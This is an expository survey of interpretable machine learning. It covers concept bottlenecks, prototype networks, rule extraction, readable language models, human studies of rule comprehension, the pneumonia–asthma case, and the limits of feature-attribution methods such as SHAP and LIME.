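At 33 × 33 pixels, the scores contain about as much information about the species as people's labels do. But the patch with the highest score for a body concept was near the body only 18% of the time, because every photograph of a species has the same labels and the head is the best clue to the species. Training on labels for individual photographs raised this to 46%, but the classifier then identified only 25% of the birds.

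These results suggest that a bottleneck without leakage reduces accuracy on the bird task by far more than the 3.7 points implied by Koh and colleagues' figures. Some of the loss could come from an incomplete list of attributes. If the list omits a marking that birdwatchers rely on, a model that uses the marking anyway is using real evidence, and people could add it to the list. Saralajew and colleagues accept that leakage can be harmless in this way, but want researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

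### Prototype networks

Instead of naming concepts, a prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* (2019). A network first divides the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and produces a list of numbers for each square. The model also stores several prototypes for each species, and each prototype is the list of numbers for a patch of some training photograph. For each prototype, the model finds the square whose numbers are closest, at a distance d, and computes

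similarity = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite. It then adds up the weighted similarities for each species. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 3.0 to a cardinal's red crest and 2.0 to its black mask, with a weight of 1 for each. These two prototypes then add 5 points to the total for "cardinal". A reader can look at the matching patches side by side and check the sum.

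On the bird photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes. It needs no concept labels, so it takes less work to build than a concept bottleneck model.

The objection about opaque detectors applies here as well. The reader can see that the model treats two patches as similar, but not whether the match is based on colour, shape or the leaves in the background. The location of a patch can also mislead, because in a deep network the numbers for one square can depend on most of the photograph, and the evidence may lie outside the patch. Saralajew and colleagues note that some newer prototype models add training penalties that encourage the squares to stay aligned with the image but do not guarantee it.

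### Extracting rules from a trained network

Rule extraction starts with a trained network and looks for rules that behave like it. The rules can then replace the network as the model, or only explain the network while it stays in use.

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) describe a replacement method in *NeuroRule*. It evolves a population of 100 rule sets over 200 generations, changing and recombining them much as PySR does with formulas. Each rule set's score is the share of cases on which it agrees with the network, regardless of the true outcome. A second version also rewards rule sets with fewer conditions.

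Kodavanti and colleagues tried this on three medical tables, about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They trained the network and the rules on patients with values in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the range, then tested both on new patients from the same range (familiar data) and on patients with more extreme values (unfamiliar data). This gave nine comparisons of each kind. The rules were less accurate than the network in eight of the nine on familiar data, but more accurate in seven of the nine on unfamiliar data. The average accuracies were:

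| Model | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 86.4% | 77.5% |
| Long rule sets extracted from the network | 84.4% | 82.5% |
| Short rule sets extracted from the network | 84.7% | 82.6% |
| Short rule sets learned directly from the data | 84.7% | 82.8% |

The long rule sets averaged between 39 and 197 conditions, depending on the dataset and split, and the short ones averaged between 1.5 and 13.9. Shortening the rules did not reduce accuracy here.

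The last row of the table suggests that the advantage on unfamiliar data came from the short rules and had little to do with the network. Extracting rules from the network is more useful when the original data are no longer available. Kodavanti and colleagues simulated this situation by giving the network random inputs and learning rules from its answers. These rules were about four points less accurate on familiar data than rules extracted using the real patient data.

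The network was also a weak baseline, with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units and standard settings. The study did not include boosted trees or a pretrained network such as TabPFN-3, which might have handled extreme values better. On the diabetes table, the extracted rules and the network scored within about one point of each other on unfamiliar data, so nearly all of the rules' advantage came from the other two tables.

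Another approach is to train a network whose weights translate directly into logic. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, pushes the weights towards −1, 0 and 1 and limits each unit's output to between 0 and 1. A unit that computes x + y − 1 then means "x and y", because the result is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Similarly, x + y means "x or y", and 1 − x means "not x".

On MONK-3, an artificial problem about classifying robots, a network of this kind became a formula that accepts any robot that has neither an octagonal body nor a blue jacket. The formula correctly classifies 97.2% of the 432 possible robots. Someone who knows the true rule can see at once that the formula omits a condition, which accepts any robot that has a green jacket and holds a sword, whatever its body shape. The formula therefore wrongly rejects the 12 such robots with octagonal bodies.

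Both studies used tabular data. Rules extracted from an image network would again refer to pixels, unless a second network supplied concepts for the rules.

### Language models built to be readable

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A readable way to do this is to look up what followed similar text in the past. Infini-gram, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues presented in 2024, finds the longest ending of the current text that also occurs in a collection of trillions of tokens, then counts what came next. If the ending occurs 20 times and "home" follows it 15 times, "home" gets a probability of 75%, and a reader can inspect all 20 passages. Infini-gram's top guess was right 47% of the time on human-written text. But when a text is unlike anything in the collection, only a very short ending will match, so Infini-gram is a poor substitute for a neural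 model on new questions.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, on Python code. They set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, which left about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do the task. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well.

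One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, single or double. The circuit has nine connections and works in two steps:

1. One unit detects that there is an opening quotation mark, and another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head (a part of the network that copies information between positions) uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal, which determines the closing mark.

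Another circuit estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary transformers of similar ability. This explanation answers the objection to bottlenecks better than any concept score could, because it goes all the way down to the input tokens.

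However, each circuit that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day, and the tasks are tiny compared with what language models do in practice. Making a model sparser at a fixed total size also makes its predictions worse. The team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and wrote that such models "are unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary transformers.

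Other designs restrict the network less. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, keep the results of attention separate from those of the other layers and limit how attention heads can mix information. In a 29-million-parameter model, the most readable setting raised the prediction error (loss) by 8% over an ordinary transformer, and their recommended setting raised it by 2.5%. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a readable design at the scale of GPT-2, a model from 2019, as having a "modest interpretability tax".

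The largest of these models is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, with about 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, put a concept bottleneck just before the model's final step. They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of training text. The score for each possible next token is then an exact sum:

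token score = contributions of the named concepts + remainder

Suppose the score for "election" is 6.0, of which "politics" contributes 3.5, "voting" 1.5 and the remainder 1.0. Removing "voting" would lower the score to 4.5. The remainder is the part of the score that the named concepts don't account for.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing. In smaller experiments that covered a thousandfold range of computing, adding the concepts reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. These results are much better than usual for such models. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey from January 2026, had noted that they typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks.

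The concepts in Steerling-8B still come from a transformer that nobody can read. The sum shows that "voting" raised the score for "election", but not how the network decided that the text was about voting. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the whole model is understandable, and acknowledge that a concept labelled "sports" could contain hidden information about gender, which would make the label misleading even though the sum was correct. The sparse transformers avoid this problem on small tasks, but they are much weaker.

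Steerling-8B is much further behind the best public models than behind open models of its own size. Training it on 1.35 trillion tokens took about 6.5 × 10^22 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Outside estimates for the largest models of 2025 are above 10^26, more than a thousand times as many. If the concepts still reduce accuracy only slightly at that scale, most of the gap comes from the size of the training run, and a company with enough computing power could largely close it. Nobody can tell from the smaller experiments whether the reduction would stay that small.

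## Checking whether a rule model is understood and true

A rule list cannot contain hidden information, as the concept scores in a bottleneck model can, so it is a faithful account of how the model makes predictions. People may still misread the rules, or read them correctly and overlook the model's mistakes. A rule that everyone understands may also be false. Before a hospital relies on a rule list, it needs to check whether its staff can use the rules and whether the rules are true of its patients.

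### Can people apply the rules?

The most direct test is to show people a learned rule and ask them about new cases. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) did this with 43 cognitive science students who knew some logic programming. The researchers made up a chemistry problem about which pairs of substances are "exothermic". The hidden rule had the same form as "grandparent", but the names didn't reveal this.

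Twenty-two of the students studied examples and tried to work out the rule, and one succeeded. The other 21 then answered an average of 1.76 out of seven questions correctly. After they read four rules that the ILP program Metagol had learned from the same examples, their average rose to 5.24. A second group of 21 students did an unrelated task instead of studying the examples and averaged 4.33 after reading the rules, so practice cannot explain most of the improvement. Five of the seven questions were yes-or-no, so guessing would have scored about 2.5. The students who averaged 1.76 were probably leaving questions unanswered, but their later average of 5.24 is still about twice what guessing would give.

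This result meets Michie's ultra-strong standard because the learned rules helped people more than the data did. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls it the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning and recommends making such learning a central goal for AI systems that do science.

A second experiment in the same paper shows that the number of rules is a poor guide to how hard a program is to understand. Seventy-eight students read programs for four family relations, with each relation's name replaced by "p". Written out in full, "great-grandparent" takes eight rules and "ancestor" only four. But the students averaged about 6.2 out of 7 on "great-grandparent" and 4.2 on "ancestor", which is recursive, like the rule for how infection spreads between wards. The students always read "ancestor" last, so tiredness may have lowered their scores on it.

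Only 32 of the 78 recognised that p meant "ancestor". Those 32 averaged 5.75, while those who gave a wrong name averaged 3.08. A hospital could quickly check whether nurses understand a rule by asking them to say what it means in their own words before asking them to apply it.

The format of the rules also affects how well people understand them. Muggleton and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which some people read an unordered set of rules and others read an ordered list. Those who read the set were three times as accurate when they described the classes. One likely reason is that readers of a list can forget that each rule depends on the ones before it.

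### Explanations that made players worse

Learned rules can also do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, tested this with a disguised version of noughts and crosses, in which players capture territories on three islands. A player wins by holding all three territories on one island or three with the same resource. An ILP program learned how to win in one, two or three moves. Its rules rely on "pairs", which are lines where a player holds two places and the third is empty:

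- To win in two moves, make a move that gives you two pairs and your opponent none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it, you can use the two-move rule.

The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, all with middling scores on a first test. They all practised on nine positions and saw the correct answers, and half also saw explanations based on the learned rules. The group with explanations did better on two-move wins, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The explanations made no difference on one-move wins, and the people who had seen them did worse on three-move wins.

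Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window". An explanation helps only if it is short enough to learn and makes the task easier than working it out directly. The one-move rule fails the second condition, because it tells players to look for a winning move, which they would do anyway. The three-move rule fails the first. If there are m templates for rules, p predicates and at most j conditions per rule, the number of possible programs with n rules is

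mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

With the game's four templates, two predicates and two conditions, this gives about 1,000 programs with two rules, a million with four and 34 billion with seven. The three-move strategy takes seven rules but, judging by the strategies people wrote down, the online participants could handle about two and a small group of students about four.

The evidence for the window is weak. The groups were small, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues also used the same experiment to estimate the limits of two and four rules and to test the theory. But the result is enough reason not to assume that an accurate, readable explanation will help.

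One possible remedy is to teach a complicated strategy in stages. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) examines how the order of lessons affects learning, since a definition people have already learned can serve as background for the next. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), Ai, Langer and colleagues used automated explanations to teach people active learning, which means choosing the most informative question to ask next.

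### Seeing the weights and missing the mistake

A nurse who can apply a rule correctly may still fail to notice when it gives a bad answer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight columns. Some people could see the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

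In the first experiment, people who saw the two-column model with its weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-column model as a black box followed theirs. Following the model more closely could have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, where the model alone was more accurate than the people using it.

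The last apartment was chosen so that the model would overprice it. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra ones raised the predicted price by $700,000. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

In the third experiment, everyone estimated all the prices before seeing the model, and showing the weights no longer made people worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights did worse again, but with it there was no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the apartment itself, which would explain both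 results.

The participants were members of the public pricing apartments with a weighted sum, so doctors using a rule list might behave differently. Still, the experiments suggest some simple precautions. Staff could make their own estimate first, and the software could flag unusual cases and hide the details of the model until someone asks for them.

The researchers benefited from reading the model, since they designed the trap by looking at the weights and noticing how much an extra bathroom was worth. Readability may therefore be more useful to someone who examines a model carefully before anyone uses it than to someone who must decide quickly.

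### Why longer rules can seem more convincing

People who examine a model also have to decide which rules to believe, and how a rule is written can affect their judgement. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) showed people pairs of learned rules and asked which was more plausible. One pair contained a rule that a mushroom is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, one ring and brown spores, and a rule that it is edible if it smells of anise. The rules in a pair were usually about equally accurate and covered similar numbers of cases, but participants did not know this.

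The researchers collected 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs of rules and measured how strongly preference correlated with length, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms (0.37) and about the quality of life in cities (0.20). For traffic accidents and films, length made no significant difference. People did not significantly prefer shorter rules in any domain, although most rule learners are designed to produce them.

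One suggested cause of the preference for longer rules is the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants read about Linda, a former student activist, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The parallel with rules is loose. Adding a condition to a rule can make it more accurate for the cases it still covers, so preferring longer rules is not necessarily an error.

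Reading "and" in a rule as "or" is clearly an error. "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means that he invited both groups, not just people who belong to both. Someone who reads "bed sores and missed appointments" this way would apply the 33% risk to every patient with either problem. When Fürnkranz and colleagues added screening questions to catch this misreading, the share of people who failed screening rose from 11% to 31% for the city rules and from 13% to 44% for the mushroom rules. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms (0.28). Writing each condition as a full statement, as in "the patient has bed sores and the patient has missed appointments", should make the meaning clearer.

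Participants also paid too little attention to how many cases supported a rule. One rule about films was right for 518 of 995 (52%), and a longer one for 29 of 55 (53%). With so few films, the second figure could easily be off by 13 percentage points, compared with 3 for the first. When participants saw such numbers, they preferred rules with higher percentages, but the number of cases had no significant effect on their choice.

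Doctors may have better reasons for distrusting short rules. In a 1993 study cited by Fürnkranz and colleagues, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations that weighed all the evidence for and against a diagnosis. A short rule can be enough to identify something without describing it fully, just as you can identify an elephant by its trunk without knowing much else about elephants. A hospital could use the short rule for predictions and separately list other typical features of the same patients. In another study, medical experts found rules more plausible with such features added.

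Convincing people is a poor goal for an explanation. *Explainable and interpretable machine learning and data mining* (Atzmueller, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2024) argues that explanations should inform people accurately, and notes that many methods aim to persuade them instead. A longer rule that is more persuasive but no more accurate only makes people more confident.

### Why the asthma rule passed every test on the data

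The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia matched the hospital records, so nobody could have found the problem by measuring accuracy.

Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients with pneumonia would die at home, but hospitals send all of them to intensive care, where only 5% die, and that 11% of other pneumonia patients die. A model that learns from these records will correctly predict a 5% risk for asthmatics. Testing will confirm the prediction, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and got the same care. If a hospital then uses the model to send home the patients it rates as low-risk, the risk for asthmatics will rise to 20%, causing 150 more deaths per 1,000 asthmatic patients.

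The model predicts how many of these patients die under the usual care, but the hospital needs to know how many would die at home. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers the same model good for a health insurer but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. The asthma rule is correct for insurers because they want to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care.

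Intensive care was probably not the only reason for the pattern. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with a history of asthma often go to a doctor sooner.

Newer and more accurate models do not avoid the problem. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained an early form of the EBM on 9,847 pneumonia patients from the original project and tested it on another 4,352. It had the highest AUC in the comparison, at 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for a random forest, but it too had learned that asthma lowers the risk.

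In its curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients. The researchers suspected that these patients had received earlier or more intensive care. Patients without a blood urea measurement seemed safer too, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. That pattern would disappear if the hospital began to test everyone.

Deleting the asthma curve, or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, makes the model less accurate on the test data, because those data reflect the effects of the old treatment policy. Deleting the curve also only partly fixes the model. In the example, the model would then treat asthmatics like everyone else and give them a risk of about 11%, still far below 20%. The correct figure is not in the records, because no asthmatic patient went home.

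Readability helped because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous. With a neural network, someone could have changed a patient's asthma entry and watched the predicted risk fall, but only if they had thought to check asthma. Doctors would probably miss a false rule that matched their expectations. A sudden jump at a round number is a warning sign that doesn't depend on medical knowledge. Caruana says such jumps almost always come from human behaviour or policy. For example, a jump at age 65 may reflect a change in insurance cover, since a patient's body does not change abruptly on that birthday.

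### When equally accurate lists name different factors

The asthma rule at least described a pattern that many models agreed on. Often the models disagree. Breiman gave the example of two statisticians whose models both fit the data but, in a passage that Rudin quotes, "give different pictures of nature's mechanism". Take another 100 patients:

| Patients | Number | Came back |
|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments and have no car | 25 | 20 |
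| Missed appointments but have a car | 5 | 3 |
| Have no car but missed no appointments | 5 | 3 |
| Neither | 65 | 6 |

One rule list predicts that everyone who missed appointments will return, and another predicts that everyone without a car will. Each makes 16 mistakes, because the two factors usually occur together and the ten patients who have only one of them are split evenly.

A hospital that only wants to know whom to call after discharge can use either list. To reduce readmissions, though, it has to know why these patients come back. Perhaps people without cars miss appointments and their illnesses go untreated, in which case the hospital should offer them rides. Or perhaps frailty causes people to give up driving, miss appointments and fall ill again, and rides would make little difference. The table fits both explanations. Data from more patients might show that one list predicts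 slightly better than the other, but not whether the conditions in it cause readmission.

Rudin prefers to investigate causes without relying on any single model. Her group's Rashomon Importance Distribution draws many random samples of the records, finds the good models for each sample, and measures how much they depend on each column. Here it would give both columns a wide range of importance, because each list uses only one of them. The hospital would then have reason not to treat either list as the explanation. But agreement among models is not strong evidence of a cause, since good models of the pneumonia data would mostly predict a lower risk for patients with asthma.

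Her other approach is matching, which compares patients who are almost identical except for one factor and lets a doctor inspect the matched patients. Rudin considers such methods fairly reliable, but they depend on what the records contain. If nobody recorded frailty, patients with and without cars could look identical on paper but differ in frailty. Matching would not have solved the asthma problem either. To learn what happens to asthmatics at home, researchers would have had to match those in intensive care with similar asthmatics who went home, and there were none.

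An experiment gives the most direct evidence. The hospital could offer rides to a random half of the patients without cars, so that frail patients are about equally common in both halves. If rides reduced readmissions from 30% to 20%, a trial with about 290 patients in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such a trial would be easy to justify, but nobody could ethically send a random half of asthmatic pneumonia patients home. Caruana and colleagues point out that medical care usually can't be randomized ethically, so researchers have to learn from the data they have.

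Evidence about the mechanism can help when an experiment is impossible, as it did with the asthma rule. The hospital could start by calling patients who missed appointments and asking why.

Testing a rule on a new population is useful if the competing explanations predict different results there. Suppose another hospital already runs a free van for its patients. If lack of transport is the problem, patients without cars should return no more often than others at that hospital. If frailty is the problem, they will still return more often. A hospital chosen at random may not provide this contrast. The asthma rule, for example, would have passed again at another hospital that sent asthmatics straight to intensive care.

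## Checking explanations added to an opaque model

A hospital that uses NYUTron cannot read the model as it could read a rule list, so it needs another way to explain each warning. Most tools for this run the model on altered versions of a case, or measure how its output responds to small changes, and then give each input a score, called a feature attribution, for its contribution. Other tools produce rules that imitate the model. Nearly all tools of both kinds give a plausible explanation, whether or not it accurately reflects how the model produced the warning.

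### What the common methods compute

LIME fits a simple model to the black box near one case. It makes many randomly altered copies of the case and gets the black box's output for each. If the case is a discharge note, each copy might leave out a few words. LIME then fits a weighted sum to the outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most, and the weights in that sum are the explanation. Kodavanti and colleagues point out that because the copies are random, running LIME twice can produce two different explanations of the same warning.

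SHAP uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. It starts with the model's average output and reveals the inputs of the case one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in output when SHAP reveals it. That change can depend on which inputs came earlier, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. With n inputs, the score of input i is

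φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have this case's values and the rest vary. The scores add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output. With 33 inputs there are about 8.6 billion sets to consider, so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample.

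A saliency map shows the gradient at each pixel of an image, meaning how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in that pixel. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes several variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps of 64 noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients in 64 steps from a blank image to the real one. Occlusion blanks out one small square at a time and records how the output changes.

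Surrogate rules imitate the black box's answers. *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, by Müller, Toborek and colleagues, summarises a program called Anchors. It starts from one case and adds conditions until the black box gives the same answer for nearly all cases that meet them. Other programs look for rules that cover the whole model. Kodavanti and colleagues took this approach with their medical networks.

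### A loan refused for two reasons

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan if the applicant has missed a payment (A) or has no regular income (B). To explain why it refused an applicant with both problems, SHAP compares them with someone who has neither. If it reveals A first, the output changes from "accept" to "refuse", so A gets all the credit and B gets none. The reverse happens if it reveals B first. SHAP averages the two orders, so each gets half the credit.

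Finding a regular income would not change the decision, because the missed payment is enough for a refusal, but the applicant might conclude that it would help.

Now suppose the model refuses only applicants who have both problems. Whichever one SHAP reveals second gets all the credit, so each again gets one half. This time, fixing either problem would get the applicant the loan. Other methods give these scores for A and B:

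| Method | Refuse if A or B | Refuse if A and B |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| LIME, all copies equal | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| LIME, close copies count more | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Removing one input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Smallest changes that reverse the decision | A and B together | A alone, or B alone |

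(For the gradients, the model computes the smaller of 1 and A + B under the first rule, and the larger of 0 and A + B − 1 under the second. In the second LIME row, each change to the applicant cuts a copy's weight to a quarter.)

SHAP often compares the applicant with a whole population instead of one person. If half the population has A and, independently, half has B, the scores are 1/8 each under the first rule and 3/8 each under the second. They differ only because the first rule refuses 75% of people and the second refuses 25%.

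Removing one input at a time correctly shows that neither change alone would help under the first rule, but a reader could take the two zeros to mean that neither problem mattered. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found a similar problem in a medical example. A patient was in shock and seizing continuously, and either sign alone was enough for the model to call for immediate treatment. Removing single words understated one of the signs, while methods that try combinations of inputs, as SHAP does, found both. SHAP can therefore be a good guide to which inputs are involved, even though it does not show what would change the decision.

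The last row of the table answers that question directly. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) defines an explanation as a set of inputs that reverses the decision when all of them are changed, but not if any is left out. The paper adds that a decision can depend on more than the model's prediction. For example, a bank might lend to a risky applicant at a high interest rate, so an input with a large effect on the predicted risk may have no effect on the decision. A decision can also have many such explanations, and finding them all can take too long.

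SHAP can even give a score of zero to the only input that matters in this sense. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two inputs:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the top row, the output is 1. Changing input 2 alone leaves it at 1, and changing input 1 alone raises it to 1.5. The average output is 0.75. Revealing input 1 first raises the average to 1, a change of +0.25. Revealing input 2 first raises it to 1.25, and revealing input 1 then lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25. Input 1's two changes average to 0, so its score is 0. Input 2 adds 0.5 when revealed first and 0 when revealed second, so its score is 0.25, although changing it alone does not affect the output.

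### A limit on what the scores can reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this kind of failure isn't confined to odd examples. Their theorem covers methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, that have two properties. The first is that the scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output. The second is that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

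The reason is easiest to see with a single input, such as income. If the model gives an applicant a risk of 0.6 and the average risk is 0.4, income must get a score of +0.2. But the score depends only on those two numbers, so the risk could be rising or falling with income at that point. With more inputs, neural networks are still flexible enough that someone could fix how a model behaves near a case, then adjust it elsewhere to give an input any score.

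Users therefore can't rely on these scores to tell whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. If a test based on them is guaranteed to recognise at least 80% of the models in which the output rises, it can be guaranteed to recognise no more than 20% of those in which it falls, and random guessing can do equally well.

This is a worst case over all possible models, and the methods might do better on trained ones. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, but all the methods were close to guessing on images.

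People use SHAP to predict the effect of a small change, although a defender could object that it was never meant for that. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took scores near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patient survival.

Their alternative is to change the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. Suppose someone wants to know whether changing ten pixels by 5% can shift an output by more than 1%. If the output never changes too abruptly, about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

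### Random weights, retrained models and known answers

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried this in 2018. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed and still outlined the object in the photograph, much as a simple edge detector would. Passing this test is only weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because an explanation can depend on the weights and still describe them wrongly.

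Other researchers retrain the model and compare the explanations. In *Signal or noise?*, networks trained to read heart traces were all accurate, but the attribution maps of networks trained from different random starting points had a correlation of only 0.52. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found that the rankings of inputs were unstable on 68% of 77 public datasets. For example, a lender's data may include income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly related. SHAP may then rank income as the most important input after one training run and the debt ratio after the next.

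Caraker and colleagues proved that no method can fully avoid this. When two inputs are closely related, equally good models can rely on different ones, as the rule lists about missed appointments and cars did. A ranking of the inputs must then change from model to model, be wrong about some of the models, or leave the two inputs tied. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models and reporting ties.

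Explanations that differ between training runs can still be faithful, since models that rely on different inputs should have different explanations. But a lender who tells an applicant "your income was the main reason" should know that another training run on the same data might have produced a different reason.

A readable model offers a better test, because its workings are known. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained an EBM to identify people who had had a heart attack, using a survey of 442,067 Americans. Its curves show exactly how much each input contributes on average. They then ran SHAP and LIME on the EBM as if it were a black box, and compared the rankings with the true one:

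- With 25 explained cases, SHAP put about 86% of pairs of inputs in the right order. With 500, it reached about 94%.
- LIME stayed at about 81%, however many cases it explained. Its top ten shared about six inputs with the true top ten.

LIME describes one case at a time, so averages may understate how well it works. Even so, this test was easy, since an EBM is mostly a sum of separate curves. Results also depend on the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored how well rankings matched the behaviour of many nearly equally good models, on a scale where random scores would get 0 and perfect ones 1. SHAP averaged 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on house prices, but they averaged 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality.

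### When removing an input is misleading

Another common test is to remove the inputs with the highest scores and see whether the model performs worse. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) shows that an explanation can pass this test and still mislead people about the data.

Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at all ages, but blood pressure also rises with age in healthy people. A good model might compute

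score = blood pressure − 0.5 × age

A 40-year-old with a blood pressure of 130 and a 60-year-old with 140 both score 110. The model uses age only to remove its effect on blood pressure. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all give age some importance, and the model performs worse without it. But a doctor who concludes from this that age is a risk factor for the disease will be wrong.

The attribution correctly shows that age enters the calculation, but it is a mistake to treat this as a fact about the disease. A readable model doesn't prevent this mistake. Someone who looked only at the weight on age in the simple formula above could draw the same wrong conclusion. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model properly without knowing how the inputs are related.

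### Planting a rule and looking for it

Researchers can also generate data from a rule they know, train a network, and see whether the explanations reveal what it has learned. Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, did this with a fictional welfare benefit that Trevor Bench-Capon invented in 1993. It pays pensioners to visit a husband or wife in hospital if they meet six conditions:

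- They are at least 60 if female, or 65 if male.
- They paid at least four of their last five contributions.
- They are married to the patient.
- They are not absent from the UK.
- They have less than £3,000 in capital.
- They live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an outpatient.

Each case had 12 relevant inputs and 52 irrelevant ones. Besides an ordinary test, the researchers made special tests in which a person met every condition except possibly one. A network could do well on a special test only if it had learned that condition.

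| Training data | Ordinary test | Age condition | Distance condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 cases, at most one failed condition each | 96.1% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 cases, at most one failed condition each | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

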